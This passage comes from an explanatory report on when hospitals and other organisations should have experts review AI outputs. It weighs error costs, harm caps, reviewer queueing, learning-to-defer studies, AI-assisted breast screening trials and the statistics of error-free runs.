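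The benefit depends on how well the score identifies errors. If the hospital chose the 20% to review at random, the total would be $96. When Ziletti and D'Ambrosi ranked answers by their measure of disagreement, the riskiest quarter contained 51% of the errors. A score that good would bring the total to about $79, only slightly less than the total for full review.

Per 1,000 cases, selective review lets through nine more errors than full review and saves $32,000 in reviewers' time. It is therefore the better choice if an uncaught error costs less than about $3,600. A hospital that is unsure of this cost can at least ask whether it is clearly above or below that figure.

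### Why a cap on harm can require full review

An average loss of $2,000 can come from many trivial errors and a few terrible ones. Suppose one error in ten could seriously injure a patient, and the score and the reviewer do as well on these errors as on others. In 10,000 cases, 50 outputs would contain such an error. Full review would miss 20 of these errors, and selective review would miss 29.

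If the hospital allows at most 20, it has to review every case. This costs $14 more per case than selective review, or about $15,600 for each additional serious error it stops. The hospital could reach the same decision by putting a high enough price on serious injury, but with a cap it doesn't have to name that price, and a regulator can check a cap more easily.

A limit of 25 would require reviewing fewer cases, about 56% if the errors outside the selected fifth are spread evenly. This reviewer could not meet a limit of 15 even by reviewing every case, so the hospital would need a more accurate model or a second check. Lonkar recommends such limits for critical errors, which a good average score cannot offset, and compares the limit with the upper end of the uncertainty range instead of the measured rate.

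Reviewing only the selected cases can also miss errors that the score cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, compared with 27 if staff also continued ordinary review.

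### What happens as reviewers near capacity

Waiting for a reviewer is also a cost, and it rises much faster than the workload. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result for a single queue with random arrivals:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much the length of reviews varies. It is 0 if every review takes the same time and may be about 1 if most are short and a few are long. The table uses c² = 1 and an average review of five minutes, so the reviewer can handle at most 12 cases an hour.

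| Cases per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9.6 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes |
| 11.9 | 99% | More than 8 hours |

From the second row to the fourth, the workload rises by less than a fifth, but the wait almost quintuples. A reviewer with little spare time cannot catch up after a busy spell before the next one begins. At 12 cases an hour, the queue would keep growing.

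If an hour's delay costs $10 and the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, waiting and review together cost about $17 per case. That leaves $3 of the $20 that full review saved, and nothing is left if the reviewer is busy 96% of the time. Under selective review, the same reviewer would receive a fifth of the cases, be busy 19% of the time, and start each case after about a minute.

AI can reduce the average time per task but still make tasks wait longer. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of tasks later come back for more than two hours of repairs, so the average is 51 minutes. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the wait rises from 33 minutes to 42 because other tasks have to wait behind the long repairs. In this example, AI shortens the wait only when manual work would fill more than about 76%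 of the available time.

In the same model, a longer queue also leads reviewers who want to minimise total cost to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. When risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the error risk at which reviewers check a draft rises from 11% to 33%. This response is sensible given the queue, but it makes review least careful when risky drafts are most common.

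Software can make the same trade-off. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) designed a system that sends a model's answer to an expert depending on the answer's likely accuracy and the current backlog. This reduces total cost when the cost of each error is known. In a hospital with a cap on harm, however, a backlog is a poor reason to release an answer that a doctor would otherwise have reviewed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes fixing the total hours of review per week and letting the excess wait. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers once the load passes a set limit.

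### What deferral does to people's total time

In research on learning to defer, software decides which cases a model handles and which go to a person. Most studies report how many cases the person receives, but this is a poor measure of the person's time because cases that are easy for a model are often quick for people too.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured the time directly. They paid members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and let them search the web. GPT-4o, which could not search, estimated the probability that each statement was true. In some versions of the task, software accepted the model's answer when the estimate was clearly high or low and sent only the uncertain statements to a person.

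| Who decided | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who saw the model's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The model alone | 73.3% | None |
| The model when confident, otherwise people who saw its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| The model when confident, otherwise people alone | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Automating the cases where the model was confident cut human time by more than half and improved accuracy, because people often overruled the model when it was right. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when it was most unsure. Showing them the model's estimate on the remaining cases added almost no benefit.

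The best arrangement took about 21 minutes of human time for each additional correct answer compared with the model alone. That time is well spent if a mistake would waste a day's work, but not if it would waste a minute's. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the best mixture of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. The participants were not experts, though, and a specialist who knows things the model doesn't could add more.

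There is less evidence from medical specialists. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) note in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* that most earlier research simulated the human experts. Their study used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays. A system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. When it could also send a case to a radiologist who saw the AI's assessment, accuracy reached 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a person.

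Sun and colleagues averaged several radiologists' readings into one, which may make the human option look more reliable than a single radiologist would be. They also did not measure time. Their system did equally well when it was given only the disease in question, without the image or the AI's output, so a table showing who should read for each disease might provide most of the benefit. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used readings from the same collection and set a price for involving the radiologist. As the price rose, the best policy became using the AI alone.

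Breast screening offers the best large-scale evidence. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women, AI sorted the images so that about 90% went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. Cancers appeared between screening rounds at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026). Screening may have missed some of these cancers. The trial established that screening with AI was no worse on this measure.

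The 44% is about what one would expect, since 1.1 readings per woman is 45% fewer than two. Reading time may fall by less than the number of readings. In a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, AI marked 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists spent 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on each of the others, so skipping the examinations marked normal would save about 43% of their reading time.

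Reading is also only part of a radiologist's job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that replacing one of Norway's two readers with AI would halve reading time but reduce the total work of radiologists at breast centres by only 4.5%. They estimate that a reading takes one minute and that each woman called back for more tests takes an hour, so one extra recall for every 60 women would cancel the saving. From Norway's recall rate of 3.2%, that would be a rise to just under 5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an early analysis of the Swedish trial, 2.2% of women were recalled with AI and 2.0% without, a difference small enough to preserve most of the saving.

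In other work, whether using a model with expert review saves time depends largely on how checking compares with doing the job from scratch. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can be worth using even with full review when people extract fields from documents, but not when checking takes nearly as much thought as deciding. Two medical studies fit this argument. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, physicians who used a model to extract data from breast cancer records spent about 3 minutes per case, including validation, compared with 46 minutes by hand. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial in Kyoto, doctors who edited a model's drafts finished discharge summaries an average of 59 seconds sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and took longer on referrals.

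### How many error-free cases justify less review

A hospital may want to reduce review after a run of good results. Suppose experts check 250 independent cases, the number of patients in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)²⁵⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 1.2%, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. A rate of 1.2% would produce about 120 errors in 10,000 later cases.

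If reviewers find no errors, dividing three by the number of cases they checked gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule of three in drug safety, where it estimates the highest plausible rate of a side effect that nobody in a trial had.

The number of clean cases needed to support dropping review depends on the stakes. With the illustrative figures, review costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 3.3%, and 89 clean cases would support a rate that low. If an uncaught error cost $50,000, the break-even rate would be 0.13% and the hospital would need about 2,250 clean cases. In Lijo's example, the break-even rate is 0.85% and the number needed is 352.

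These figures assume that the experts find every error and that the cases are independent. If the experts catch only 60% of errors, finding none in 250 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2%. If the 250 cases are 25 queries that each ran at ten practices, and a faulty query fails at all ten, the hospital has only 25 independent cases and the upper limit is about 11%.

A clean record also applies only to the system and the people that produced it. A new model, or the same model with edited instructions, may fail on cases that the earlier version handled well. Lonkar would treat a change to the model, prompt, preprocessing or risk threshold as creating a new version that has to qualify again. Even if the software stays the same, its cases become harder when a clinic starts to see older patients who take more drugs and have worse kidney function.

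Reviewers can also become less accurate over a long session. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites research in which radiologists' detection rate for abnormal mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. If the catch rate in the illustrative case fell by the same 12 points, from 60% to 48%, full review would still be worthwhile, but uncaught errors would rise from 20 to 26 per 1,000 cases.

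After the hospital cuts back on review, it needs a way to notice a change. Saketos and colleagues point out that answers accepted without review provide no feedback, so an overly optimistic estimate can persist indefinitely. In the example, reviewing a random 5% of the unselected cases would cost $1.60 per case and keep the estimate current.

### What the formula leaves out

The inequality combines the cost of the reviewer, which the hospital pays, with the harm from a wrong dose, which falls mostly on the patient. If the hospital bears only a quarter of the $2,000 loss, a review costs it $40 and saves it $15 on average. The hospital would save money by ending reviews, even though they are worthwhile when the patient's loss is counted in full. Liability rules and mandatory caps can narrow that gap.

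The formula also treats the catch rate as fixed, although people learn to spot mistakes by reviewing work and doing it by hand. A pharmacist who has not built a code list for two years may stop noticing when one is incomplete. In the illustrative case, reviews cost the hospital more than they save once the catch rate falls below 40%. The cost of automation should include the time needed to maintain those skills, but this won't appear in the first year's figures.

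Finally, the model and the reviewer may make the same mistakes. Suppose that 20 of the 50 errors in 1,000 cases come from information missing from the record. Reviewers who rely on the record can't see those errors, but they catch the other 30, so the catch rate is 60%, as before. A second reviewer who reads the same record will miss the same 20, rather than catching 60% of them and letting only eight through.

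In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring said that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. As one remedy, Moehring suggested training AI tools to concentrate on information the person is not already using. A hospital can also have the second reviewer gather information the model never had, for example by phoning the patient.
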